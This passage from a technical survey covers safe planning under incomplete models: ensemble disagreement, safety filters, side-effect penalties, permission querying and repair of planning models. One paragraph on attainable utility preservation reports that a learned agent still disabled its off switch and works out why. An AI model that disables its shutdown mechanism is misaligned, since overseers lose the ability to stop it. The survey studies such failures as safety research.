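| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
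| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

With the true dynamics, MOBILE's score fell by more than 80% on five of the nine datasets, and by 22% and 31% on two others.

Sims and colleagues trace the failure to the length of the simulated trajectories. Because prediction errors build up, these methods start from a recorded state and simulate only a few steps. The agent uses each step to update $Q(s,a)$, its estimate of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

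$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

The update corrects the estimate for $s$ using the estimate for the next state $s'$. But the agent can reach some states only in the last simulated step. Updates use the estimates for these states but never correct them, so they can be far too high. The policy then learns to head for these "edge-of-reach" states, and the overestimates spread to other states.

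Errors in predicted rewards can't explain the overestimates. On Walker2d, the estimated values would have required rewards of around $10^8$ per step, but the rewards in the simulated trajectories stayed below 10. Sims and colleagues also built a simple two-dimensional environment in which training with the true dynamics failed in the same way. Correcting the estimates at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states sampled, solved the problem.

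RAVL applies the caution to the value estimates. It trains an ensemble of $Q$ networks and uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state:

$$Q^n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_i Q^i(s', \pi(s'))$$

The value networks disagree most at edge-of-reach states because training never corrects their estimates there, so taking the minimum across the networks lowers those estimates most. RAVL doesn't penalize uncertain dynamics, but it performed about as well as MOBILE with learned dynamics models and still worked with the true dynamics.

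This result weakens the benchmark evidence for uncertainty penalties. Sims and colleagues found that the penalties tend to be larger where the $Q$ networks disagree, since both increase with distance from the data. A penalty may therefore score well because it keeps the agent away from uncorrected value estimates rather than because it detects false predictions. Learned models are also very accurate on these benchmarks, so they are a poor test of how penalties perform when a model omits a serious effect. Sims and colleagues regard model errors as a separate problem and suggest combining RAVL with a penalty where such errors are large.

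### Planning for the average or the worst case

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether offline agents need pessimism at all. Pessimistic methods roughly choose the policy with the best result in the worst plausible model, while the Bayesian approach chooses the one with the best average result:

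$$\max_\pi \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}} J_m(\pi) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{m \sim P}\big[J_m(\pi)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of models consistent with the data and $P$ gives each one a probability. In practice, an ensemble approximates both.

One example is a choice between two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and the data contain no plays of the second. The ensemble's estimated uncertainty was about ten times as large for the second machine as for the first. An agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty always plays the first machine. The Bayesian agent tries the second one briefly and then keeps playing whichever seems better. It loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains much more if that machine is far better.

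Their algorithm for harder tasks, NEUBAY, often simulates 64 to 512 steps at a time. Long trajectories reduce the overestimation that Sims and colleagues found, because the agent discounts the value estimate at the end of a longer trajectory more heavily. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that estimate has a weight of 0.95 after five steps but less than 0.01 after 500. NEUBAY still uses ensemble disagreement, but only to decide where to cut a trajectory short. On 33 datasets from two benchmarks, it performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods overall and set new best results on seven. In the more realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data that covered a moderate range of behaviour.

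The case for pessimism is based on worst-case performance. Kidambi and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no offline algorithm can do much better than an idealized version of MOReL. NEUBAY's scores don't contradict that result, because they measure performance on particular tasks.

In the warehouse, the two standards can lead to different plans. Suppose there is a 5% chance that every pallet placed in the space by the door blocks the door, and a 95% chance that none does. The first pallet there is worth 10 − 5 = 5 points on average, three fewer than in the deeper space. But if the door stays clear, the robot gains two extra points for each later pallet it stores there. With three or more pallets to store, the policy with the best average therefore tries the space by the door once, while a planner that prepares for the worst case never does. Trying it is reasonable if the 100-point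 penalty covers all the harm from a blocked door and someone can clear it quickly, but it is hard to justify at a fire exit.

Both approaches consider only the plausible models they have. If none of those models includes the blocking effect, the door stays clear even in the worst case they consider, so both planners use the space beside it.

### When all the networks miss the same effect

For a single predicted quantity with true value $y$, we can split the average squared error of $M$ networks into two parts:

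$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - y)^2 = (\bar f - y)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2$$

where $\bar f$ is the average prediction. The last term is the disagreement, measured as a variance. The term before it is the error the networks have in common, which they can't reveal by disagreeing. In the example with four networks, the predictions are 0, 0, 0 and 0.04, and the door is really blocked, so $y = 1$. The shared error is 0.98 and the variance is 0.0003. The penalty changed the planner's choice only because one network differed slightly from the rest. If all four had predicted 1%, the space by the door would have kept its value of 9 for every $\lambda$.

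The networks in an ensemble can all miss the same effect because they learn from the same data. If the records contain no wide pallets, more records from the same source may make the networks' predictions agree more closely without adding the missing effect. The networks also use the same variables, so if none of these describes the door, they make no predictions about it to compare.

The design of the networks can have the same result. MOReL's networks predict changes, and the model multiplies each predicted change by the standard deviation of the changes recorded for that variable. If no door became blocked or clear during data collection, this standard deviation is zero, so by the paper's formula every network predicts that every door stays as it was. The networks agree perfectly for the same reason that a STRIPS planner predicts a clear door. Disagreement about other variables might still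 mark the action as unfamiliar.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, give the clearest experimental evidence of a shared blind spot. They trained three networks to predict how a T-shaped block moves when a robot pushes it. The networks predict features that a fixed image network computes from camera images, together with the pusher's position and velocity. Khan and Šiljak then changed the simulated physics partway through 200 runs and compared each run with an identical one without the change:

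| Change | Error in the block's predicted position | Difference between predicted and observed features | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | ×2.79 | ×2.08 | ×0.77 |
| More friction | ×1.45 | ×1.30 | ×1.07 |
| Sudden shove, as it happens | ×11.2 | ×5.08 | ×1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the networks' predictions became much worse while their disagreement fell. The networks couldn't have predicted the shove, but two steps later, when it was visible in their input, disagreement had fallen to 0.74 times its usual level. A lighting change, which doesn't affect the block's movement, raised disagreement more than any physical change did.

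Khan and Šiljak found that the networks made almost no use of how the block had been moving. Replacing the earlier camera frames with copies of the current one changed the prediction error by at most a few percent, even on the slippery floor. In the training data, friction never varied and the block moved only while the robot pushed it, so its earlier motion added little information and all three networks learned to ignore it. Khan and Šiljak argue that a more varied ensemble wouldn't solve this, but they didn't test one.

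The experiment covers one task, and the three networks were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published model they imitate. But the published model does not account for the block's motion either. The slippery floor also appeared only after training, so the experiment is more like a warehouse that installs new doors than one whose log contained the effect all along.

Elsewhere, disagreement does track error. In Khan and Šiljak's tests under normal conditions, its rank correlation with error was 0.56 one step ahead but fell to 0.22 by step 15. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports better results for a robot world model that predicts 45 state variables. Among predictions the same number of steps ahead, the correlation was still at least 0.58, so disagreement was not simply increasing with time.

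These results may not hold far from the training data. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), disagreement between five networks had a correlation of 0.678 with prediction error when the actions came from a policy for the task, but only 0.027 when they were random. In *Biased Dreams* (2026), Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues started simulations in Dreamer-style models from unfamiliar states. Disagreement was high at first but soon fell to normal levels, while errors in the robot's predicted position kept growing. The predicted states appeared to drift back towards familiar ones, where the networks agree. The models also predicted higher rewards than the robot would have earned. In an ensemble that predicted the robot's physical state directly, disagreement stayed high as predictions became unstable.

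*Wrong Together* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, separates shared errors from individual ones. Disagreement between language models was better at identifying wrong estimates of differences than wrong estimates of absolute levels, probably because an error that affects both sides equally cancels out in a comparison. The researchers needed outside evidence to reduce the shared error. They measured each question's bias in seven countries and subtracted it in others, which lowered the average error from 0.194 to 0.129. Planners also compare actions, but a missing blocking effect changes the value of only the space by the door, so the error doesn't cancel out.

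### Adapting to errors during operation

A robot gets outside evidence each time it acts. In Khan and Šiljak's tests, the difference between predicted and observed features rose with each physical change in the table, even when disagreement fell. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) built a safety filter that uses this difference. A safety filter checks each action a controller proposes and substitutes a safer one if the predicted result is too dangerous.

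Their filter compares the latent state $\hat z_t$ that the world model predicted with the latent state $z_t$ that the encoder infers from the new camera images. It keeps a record of these errors and computes a radius $q$ intended to cover a chosen share of them, such as 80%. After an error larger than the radius, the filter aims for higher coverage, which tends to enlarge the radius. After smaller errors, the radius can shrink. The filter then judges the next predicted state by the lowest safety value $V$ within that distance:

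$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z_{t+1} \rVert \le q} V(z)$$

A fixed upper limit on $q$ keeps the filter from considering states that are too far from the prediction to be realistic.

Cao and Bansal compared the new filter with three others. LatentSafe doesn't adapt. UNISafe treats states as unsafe when an ensemble disagrees about them. ACoFi adjusts its safety threshold when its value estimates are inconsistent with each other. In a simulated driving task, the car moved 1.5 times as fast in a slippery area as it had in training. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its alarm threshold until the car crashed, and LatentSafe and ACoFi also failed to prevent a collision. The new filter detected the growing prediction errors and steered the car away in time.

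The results were more mixed when a simulated robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The new filter had the fewest failures when the world model made only its ordinary errors. When Cao and Bansal delayed the camera images or changed the model's time step, UNISafe had fewer failures than the new filter but often stopped the arm from finishing the task, so the new filter had the highest success rate.

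They also ran 480 tests on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying recorded movements that had originally succeeded or failed. When the recording included a sudden jerk, the new filter and UNISafe both prevented many of the failures, while the other two filters prevented few. With delayed images, the best of the older filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. Because the arm replayed recorded movements, these tests don't show whether it could have finished the task after an intervention.

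Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their filter is reactive and has no formal safety guarantee. It helps most when small errors come before serious harm, as when a car slides before reaching an obstacle. If a single action blocks the door, the prediction error appears only once the pallet is in place. The filter may then be more cautious with the next pallet if its safety value is lower for states with a blocked door. If the encoder maps clear and blocked doors to the same latent state, the observation matches the prediction and the radius doesn't grow.

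## Feedback and limits on change for effects outside the model

If a robot's model has no variable for whether a door is blocked, only feedback from people or a general rule against changing things can keep the robot from blocking it. There are three main methods. In one, the agent learns a penalty for side effects from people's reactions and minimizes it as long as the main task doesn't suffer too much. In another, the agent leaves things as they are unless it has permission, and asks about the changes that would help it most. The third penalizes actions that reduce what the agent can do afterwards.

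In their 2020 review, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar classify negative side effects by seven properties, which affect how well each method works:

| Property | Range | Consequence for the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | Learning from feedback suits harms that people can tolerate until the agent has learned |
| Reversibility | Reversible or not | Some penalties on change count only irreversible effects |
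| Avoidability | Avoidable or not | A learned penalty can reduce unavoidable harm, while an agent that needs permission may have to give up the task |
| Frequency | Common or rare | Feedback may never include a rare case |
| Stochasticity | Certain or a matter of chance | A few harmless trials can hide an effect that occurs by chance |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | Feedback can work if only a person notices the harm |
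| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or doesn't | If the harm also stops the task, the agent already has a reason to avoid it |

### A learned penalty within a permitted loss

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, proposed keeping the penalty for side effects separate from the reward for the task. The agent may give up a limited amount of task reward, called the slack $\delta$, to reduce the penalty:

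$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[\text{side-effect penalty of } \pi] \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^*(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) \le \delta$$

Here $V^*(s_0)$ is the best possible value for the task alone, starting from state $s_0$. Someone has to decide how much delay is acceptable in total, but not how many minutes of delay it is worth accepting to avoid splashing one pedestrian.

A longer paper by the same researchers, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), includes a simulated car that pays 1 for each fast move and 2 for each slow one. Driving fast through a puddle has a penalty of 5, or 10 if pedestrians are nearby. Suppose the car's route has ten moves and three puddles, one of them beside pedestrians. Ignoring discounting, the best plans are:

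| Slack | Where the car slows down | Driving cost | Side-effect penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nowhere | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | At the puddle beside pedestrians | 11 | 10 |
| 2 | There and at one other puddle | 12 | 5 |
| 3 | At all three puddles | 13 | 0 |

The paper's algorithm finds the smallest slack that avoids all side effects by solving the task twice, once with every action and once without the harmful ones. The slack is the difference in cost between the two solutions, here 13 − 10 = 3. If the task has no solution without the harmful actions, the side effects are unavoidable and a person has to choose the slack.

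The paper also gives a much stricter formula that enforces the limit at each step. It allows an action only if it loses at most $(1-\gamma)\delta$ compared with the best action in that state. This keeps the total discounted loss within $\delta$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a slack of $\delta = 3$, no single action may lose more than 0.15. Taken literally, this rule would never allow the car to slow down, because slowing down loses 1.

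The agent can learn the penalty by asking about randomly chosen actions, asking people to approve or reject actions, letting a person correct it as it works, comparing its plan with a demonstration, or exploring in a simulator that supplies penalties. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, then uses this feedback to predict penalties in new situations.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested these options in the driving task and in one where a robot pushes a box across a room and may dirty a rug. Corrections needed the fewest examples, but a person has to watch the robot constantly. With random questions or strict approval, 500 answers were enough to greatly reduce side effects. Demonstrations were less reliable because the agent learned nothing about situations the person didn't visit. Strict approval did worse when side effects were unavoidable, because it rejects mild and severe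 harms alike, so the agent can't tell which is milder.

### Recognizing the situation without representing the harm

Neither task has a variable for the harm. The box-pushing robot's state includes its position, whether it is pushing the box and what kind of surface it is on, but not whether the rug is dirty. The robot can still learn that pushing a box over a rug brings a penalty. Similarly, a warehouse robot without a symbol for a blocked door can learn to avoid store(pallet, door), because the action names the door and a person can object to the action.

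This works only if the agent can recognize the situations that lead to harm. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the surface type from one task, and the puddles and pedestrians from the other, the agents became worse at avoiding side effects. In the worked example, a car that knows only its speed would learn an average penalty of 2 for each fast move. With a slack of 3, it could slow down for any three of the ten moves, and every choice of three would look equally good. If it chose at random, the average penalty would fall from 20 to 14, whereas a car that recognizes puddles could avoid the penalty entirely. To be sure of avoiding splashes, the car that knows only its speed would have to drive slowly all the way, which takes a slack of 10.

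A learner that used the car's position could memorize where the puddles are, but this would not help on another road or after the puddles dried.

The method also attaches each penalty to one action in one state. Suppose a warehouse has two exits and people are in danger only if both are blocked. Leaving a pallet by one exit is then harmful only if the robot has already blocked the other. If the robot's state doesn't record that, it receives contradictory feedback about the same action. Saisubramanian and colleagues limit the method to side effects that are immediate, certain and not safety-critical, and that don't prevent the agent from completing its task.

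Later researchers have extended the approach. Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, combined slack with human feedback to reduce harm that several agents cause together. In two test domains, coordinated agents avoided side effects better than uncoordinated ones. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) presents an agent that switches to whichever type of feedback it expects to be most informative about the penalty. This can save people time, but the agent still needs variables that distinguish harmful situations from harmless ones.

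### Asking permission to change things

An agent can also treat every feature of the world as fixed until a person says otherwise. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, divides features into free (the agent may change them), locked (it may not) and unknown. Until it has asked, the agent treats unknown features as locked, so it looks for the best plan that changes only free features.

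Asking about everything would wear people out, so the agent first works out which answers could matter. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch across a building. Its shortest route would dirty a carpet, and others involve moving boxes or opening a door. One box and one door aren't on any route the robot would choose, whatever the answers, so it doesn't ask about them.

If it can ask only once, about at most $k$ features, it chooses the question with the smallest possible regret. The maximum regret of a question $q$ is

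$$\mathrm{MR}(q) = \max_{\pi'} \left( V^{\pi'} - \max_{\pi \in \Pi(q,\pi')} V^{\pi} \right)$$

where $\pi'$ is a plan that changes at most $k$ unknown features. The worst case for the question is that the features $\pi'$ changes are free and all other unknown features are locked. The set $\Pi(q,\pi')$ contains the plans that the robot could then safely use: those whose only changes to unknown features are ones that it asked about and that $\pi'$ also makes.

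Suppose the warehouse robot has a 12-minute route that changes nothing. Driving over a clean floor would take 6 minutes but dirty it. Opening a door would take 8 minutes, and opening the door and moving a crate would take 5. If the robot can ask about two features, the options are:

| The robot asks about | Worst case | Its time then | Its time with the best question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
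| Floor and door | It may change only the door and crate | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Door and crate | It may change only the floor | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Floor and crate | It may change only the door and crate | 12 | 5 | 7 |

The robot should ask about the floor and the door, although neither answer alone would permit the fastest route. If it instead asked about the features on the fastest route, it would ask about the door and the crate, and in the worst case it would be left with its original 12-minute plan.

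Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a small grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Their algorithm found questions as good as those found by exhaustive search, in less time. Its advantage over a simpler rule was largest when many features were relevant and the robot could ask about only a few.

That algorithm requires the robot to know at least one safe plan already. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, deal with the case where it knows none. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it either has permission for a complete plan or knows that no permitted plan exists. In one example, both possible routes change feature A, and one also changes B while the other changes C. The chance that the robot is allowed to change a feature is 50% for A and 60% each for B and C. Asking about A first takes 1.7 questions on average,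 because a refusal rules out both routes. Choosing the route most likely to be safe, and asking first about the feature on it that the robot is most likely to be allowed to change, takes 2.24 questions on average.

In tests with up to 14 carpets, the paper's two rules for choosing what to ask needed almost as few questions as the best possible strategy. Calculating that strategy took 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, far longer than either rule took.

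The robot leaves the door alone if it gets no answer, which is an advantage when the door is a fire exit. But Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot has the complete model and is uncertain only about what people want. If the model has a symbol for a blocked door but omits that storing a pallet beside the door blocks it, the robot predicts that the door will stay clear. It therefore classifies the plan as safe and doesn't ask. If the symbol is missing too, the door isn't among the features the robot could ask about.

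### Penalties for lost options

People can't answer questions about every object in a warehouse, so some methods use a general measure of disruption. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many states the agent can no longer reach. The agent receives its task reward minus $\beta d$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and

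$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state, $s'_t$ is a baseline state for comparison, and $R(x; s)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $s$. In the simplest version, $R$ is 1 if the agent can get there eventually and 0 if it can't.

Suppose the warehouse model has three yes-or-no facts: whether the pallet is stored, whether the door is blocked and whether a power cable is intact. These give eight states, all reachable at first. Storing the pallet by the door blocks the door and crushes the cable. The robot can move the pallet away again but can't repair the cable, so it can no longer reach the four states with an intact cable, and $d = 4/8 = 0.5$. If the space by the door is worth 10 points and the deeper one 8, any $\beta$ above 4 makes the robot choose the deeper space, even if no one has told it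 that cables matter.

The blocked door adds nothing to this penalty, because the robot can clear it. A version that discounts states by the time needed to reach them would add a small penalty for the delay.

Much depends on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues compared three: the state at the start, the state if the agent had never acted, and the state if it had skipped only its latest action (stepwise inaction). In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a diner. In another, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, and in a third it has to push a box aside without trapping it in a corner. With the discounted penalty, the agents behaved as follows:

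| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi off the belt | Rescues the vase | Doesn't trap the box |
| Never acting | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase, then puts it back to break | Doesn't trap the box |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase | Doesn't trap the box |

If the penalty measures change from the starting state, the agent tries to prevent changes that other people make. If it measures change from what would have happened had the agent never acted, an agent that saves a vase has a reason to break it afterward, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, avoids both problems but can miss damage when doing nothing would be worse. For example, if a car on a winding road would crash whenever the driver did nothing, spilling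 coffee in it adds no penalty.

These results were obtained under favourable conditions. For each test, Krakovna and colleagues chose the $\beta$ that scored best on a measure that included the side effect. A designer who hadn't foreseen the side effect couldn't choose $\beta$ this way. They also used a perfect model to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing. Calculating reachability between all pairs of states is impractical in anything much larger than these small grids.

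Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and penalize any change in how well it could pursue them:

$$\mathrm{penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

where $Q_i$ is the most reward the agent could expect from auxiliary function $i$ after its next action, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The idea is that serious damage interferes with many goals at once. Spilled paint, for example, affects every goal that needs a clean floor. In small grid environments, five random reward functions were enough to prevent side effects, although none of them described the harm.

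The penalty covers gains as well as losses, partly so that the agent won't resist being switched off, but a version that learned by trial and error still disabled its off switch. In a simplified case with $\gamma = 0.996$, staying on forever has a value of 250 under an auxiliary function that rewards being on. Doing nothing for one step and then disabling the switch has a value of 249, so disabling it now adds a penalty of only 1. Simulating several steps of doing nothing can correct this, but the agent then needs a model that predicts the shutdown.

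*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) extends the method to large random worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die. With a single random auxiliary reward, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an encoder learned this reward from observations, so nobody had to list the objects worth protecting. But the encoder, like other ways of compressing states, may discard a detail that matters.

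*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes rewarding an agent for staying able to perform tasks it might receive later. This reward can also give the agent a reason to interfere with people's activities, so the method compares the agent's abilities with those it would have had under a baseline policy.

All of these penalties measure what the agent itself can still do. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, argue that an agent should also consider effects on others. If a pallet blocks a fire exit, for example, a robot that can lift it loses almost nothing, but a person who can't may be trapped. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, describe planners that try to keep other agents' goals reachable. In their example, a truck leaks oil that blocks the paths of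 a beaver and a raccoon, and the planner can have the truck clean up some of it.

### Penalties calculated from an incomplete model

The oil example works because someone put the oil and its consequences into the model. If the warehouse model lacks a fact for the cable, it has only four states. The robot can still reach all of them after crushing the cable, so the penalty is zero. If the model includes the fact but omits the crushing effect, the robot predicts an intact cable and the penalty is again zero. Raising $\beta$ makes no difference in either case.

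Djaffal and colleagues make the same point about models written by language models. A planner can calculate reachability or attainable utility correctly and still miss a harm if the model omits the people affected, the options they had or the consequences of an action. This is a practical concern, since most of the game models in their study didn't match the reference exactly.

Saisubramanian and colleagues' experiments include a rough test of how much the model matters. The researchers adapted relative reachability to use a model of side effects learned from random questions, and it did poorly no matter how many questions the agent asked. With a perfect model of the side effects, it did much better and sometimes matched an agent that knew every harmful action in advance. The adapted version differs considerably from the original, so these results are weak evidence about the original method.

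An agent that learns from real experience can do better than one that relies on a faulty model. If Turner and colleagues' trial-and-error version can observe the cable, it can learn that crushing the cable reduces future rewards, even if nobody listed that effect. To learn this, it would have to crush some cables in training. If it can't observe the cable, it can still learn a lower average value for storing pallets there, but only if one of its auxiliary rewards depends on something the cable powers.

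| Method | The model has a fact for blocked doors but omits the effect | The model has no fact for blocked doors |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty learned from feedback | Works if the agent recognizes when it is storing a pallet by a door | Works under the same condition |
| Permission to change features | The robot expects no change and doesn't ask | There is no feature to ask about |
| Reachability penalty calculated from the model | Zero for blocking the door | Zero for blocking the door |

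Klassen and colleagues see one advantage in learned models, which may have much larger vocabularies than models written for a single task. A planner could then avoid unnecessary changes to facts the user never thought to mention, for instance by changing as few facts as possible. This works only if the learner includes effects unrelated to the current goal, but many learners prefer the smallest model that fits the data.

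### Help that doesn't depend on the agent's variables

A person can also protect something by changing the agent's surroundings, for example by covering the rug or moving it. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping. The agent shares examples of its planned behaviour, and the person picks a change that reduces the harm enough to be worth making. The agent doesn't need to know why the rug was covered or moved, so this works even if its model has no variable for rugs. Environment shaping can also prevent harms that the agent couldn't have avoided, as when a rug covers the whole floor.

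In a box-pushing test with 24 possible changes, a simulated designer needed to see at most five of the robot's trajectories to find a change that prevented all side effects without lengthening the robot's route. Learning from feedback failed in the same test, partly because the robot's state left out the features that mattered and partly because the slack was zero. However, the simulated designer knew the penalties for the side effects. A real person may not foresee the harm or be able to rearrange the building. A permanent change may also get in the way of other robots or later tasks.

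Klassen and colleagues suggest that if a planner offers several different plans, a user may reject one because of an effect that the model can't represent. For example, a warehouse worker who sees "store the pallet by door 3" may know that door 3 is the fire exit. Comparing plans takes more effort than approving a single plan, and it helps only if at least one of them leaves the exit clear.

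## Human review and repair of action models

A worker who rejects a plan because it puts a pallet by the fire exit prevents one blocked exit. The robot's model still omits the blocking effect, so its next plan may block another. To prevent that, someone has to find the omission and correct the model. A reviewer can inspect four things, and the omission looks different in each:

| What the reviewer inspects | What the missing effect looks like |
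|---|---|
| The list of preconditions and effects | There is no line about the door |
| A sample plan | The robot stores the pallet by the door and the plan ends |
| The agent's answer to a question about what an action would do | The pallet is in storage and the door is clear |
| A rollout, which is a series of states that a world model predicts | The door is clear in the last image |

### Finding a line that isn't there

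If the model wrongly listed "the door becomes clear" as an effect of storing a pallet, a reviewer could catch the error by reading that line, but to notice a missing line, the reviewer has to think of it first. If each of ten actions could involve 20 facts, there are 400 places where a precondition or effect could be missing, and most of them are correctly empty. If the vocabulary has no symbol for a blocked door, even a reviewer who checks all 400 won't find the omission.

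There is little direct evidence on how well people review and repair action models. The closest user study tested myPDDL, a set of tools for writing models in PDDL, the standard planning language. *Planning in the Wild* (2015) describes how eight people new to planning watched a 30-minute tutorial, then had six minutes per model to find errors in 54-line models, each with 17 planted errors. Strobel and Kirsch (2020), in *MyPDDL*, report that people who used the toolkit's syntax highlighting found 36% more errors than people who didn't. That figure counts all types of error together, so it doesn't show whether people overlook missing lines more often than wrong ones. Highlighting also can't mark a missing line. The claim that missing lines are harder to spot therefore rests mainly on reasoning.

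Comparing two descriptions of the same action can reveal a missing effect. If two language models each describe the store action and only one lists blocked(door), the reviewer can decide whether to accept or reject that effect. Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025), in *LLMs as Planning Modelers*, recommend generating several candidate models because a single one may not capture all the constraints that people expect. RADAR, a decision-support system covered by Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati in *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning*, compares the planner's model with the user's understanding of the task. It explains a plan by pointing out parts of the planner's model that the user may not share, and the user can override them. Neither comparison helps if both sides omit the same effect.

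### Reviewing plans

Some omissions are easier to notice in a plan than in a list of preconditions and effects. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), users review an action model written by a language model, then give feedback again when a planner uses it. The first review is not expected to catch every error, because users may not think of a constraint until they see a plan that violates it. If a plan fails, the missing precondition or effect may belong to the action that failed or to an earlier one.

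*An Integrated Development Environment for Planning Domain Modeling* (Li and Zhuo, 2018) presents KAVI, a tool that helps users work through a plan by displaying each action's preconditions and effects and the predicted state at any step. It also flags any action whose preconditions don't hold. But when the model lacks the blocking effect, the preconditions of every action in the plan appear to hold, so KAVI flags nothing. The reviewer has to notice that the predicted state wrongly shows the door as clear.

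Automatic checks often fail to catch missing effects too. In *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) have language models revise a planning model until at least one planner can solve a sample problem. This can reveal a missing effect that the goal depends on, but a missing harmful effect usually makes the problem easier to solve, so the model passes. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) found faulty preconditions and effects even in models from successful trials, where nothing the agent did had exposed them.

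### Repair from accepted and rejected plans

Once a reviewer knows that a plan is wrong, a program can search for the error, a process called domain repair. *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance* (Lin, Grastien and Bercher, 2023) used positive plans, which work in reality although the faulty model forbids them. *Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) added negative plans, which the model allows although they fail in reality. For each negative plan, someone has to name the step that fails.

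The program can add or remove individual preconditions and effects. It searches for the smallest set of changes that makes every positive plan reach its goal and every negative plan fail at the named step and no earlier.

Suppose the warehouse model describes two actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| store(pallet, door) | The robot is carrying a pallet | The pallet is in storage and the robot is carrying nothing |
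| drive(door) | The door is not blocked | The robot is outside |

The robot starts inside by a clear door, carrying a pallet. The planner proposes that it store the pallet by the door and then drive out. A worker rejects the plan because the stored pallet will block the door and make step 2 fail. The worker also confirms that the robot could drive out at the start, while carrying the pallet. This gives the program one negative plan and one positive plan.

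The program then works as follows:

1. It runs every plan in the current model. The negative plan wrongly succeeds.
2. For each plan with the wrong result, it lists changes of which at least one is necessary. Here there are four, which the table below shows.
3. It picks the smallest set of changes that includes at least one from each list, known as a minimum hitting set.
4. It applies those changes and runs the plans again. If any result is still wrong, it adds a new list and returns to step 3. A new list can be conditional, meaning that it applies only if the program keeps a certain earlier change.

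| Possible change | Negative plan fails at step 2 | Robot can drive out with a pallet | Robot can drive out empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing a pallet blocks the door | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driving out requires carrying a pallet | Yes | Yes | No |
| Driving out requires a blocked door | Yes | No | No |
| Driving out requires being outside already | Yes | No | No |

The positive plan rules out the last two changes. Each of the first two satisfies both of the worker's plans on its own, so the program may return either.

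### When the smallest repair is wrong

If the program decides that the robot must carry a pallet to drive out, it makes the model worse. In the model, the robot can no longer leave empty, and doors are still predicted to stay clear. A planner told to keep the fire exit clear would still put a pallet in front of it. The worker can rule out this requirement with one more positive plan, in which an empty robot drives through a clear door.

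Sometimes the true repair isn't even among the smallest. Suppose the robot can also drop a crate by a door, and the model omits that this also blocks the door. If the worker rejects a second plan, in which the robot drops a crate by the door and then tries to drive out, the true repair takes two changes, one for each action. The false rule about carrying something explains both failures with one change, so the program will choose it until the worker supplies a plan that contradicts it.

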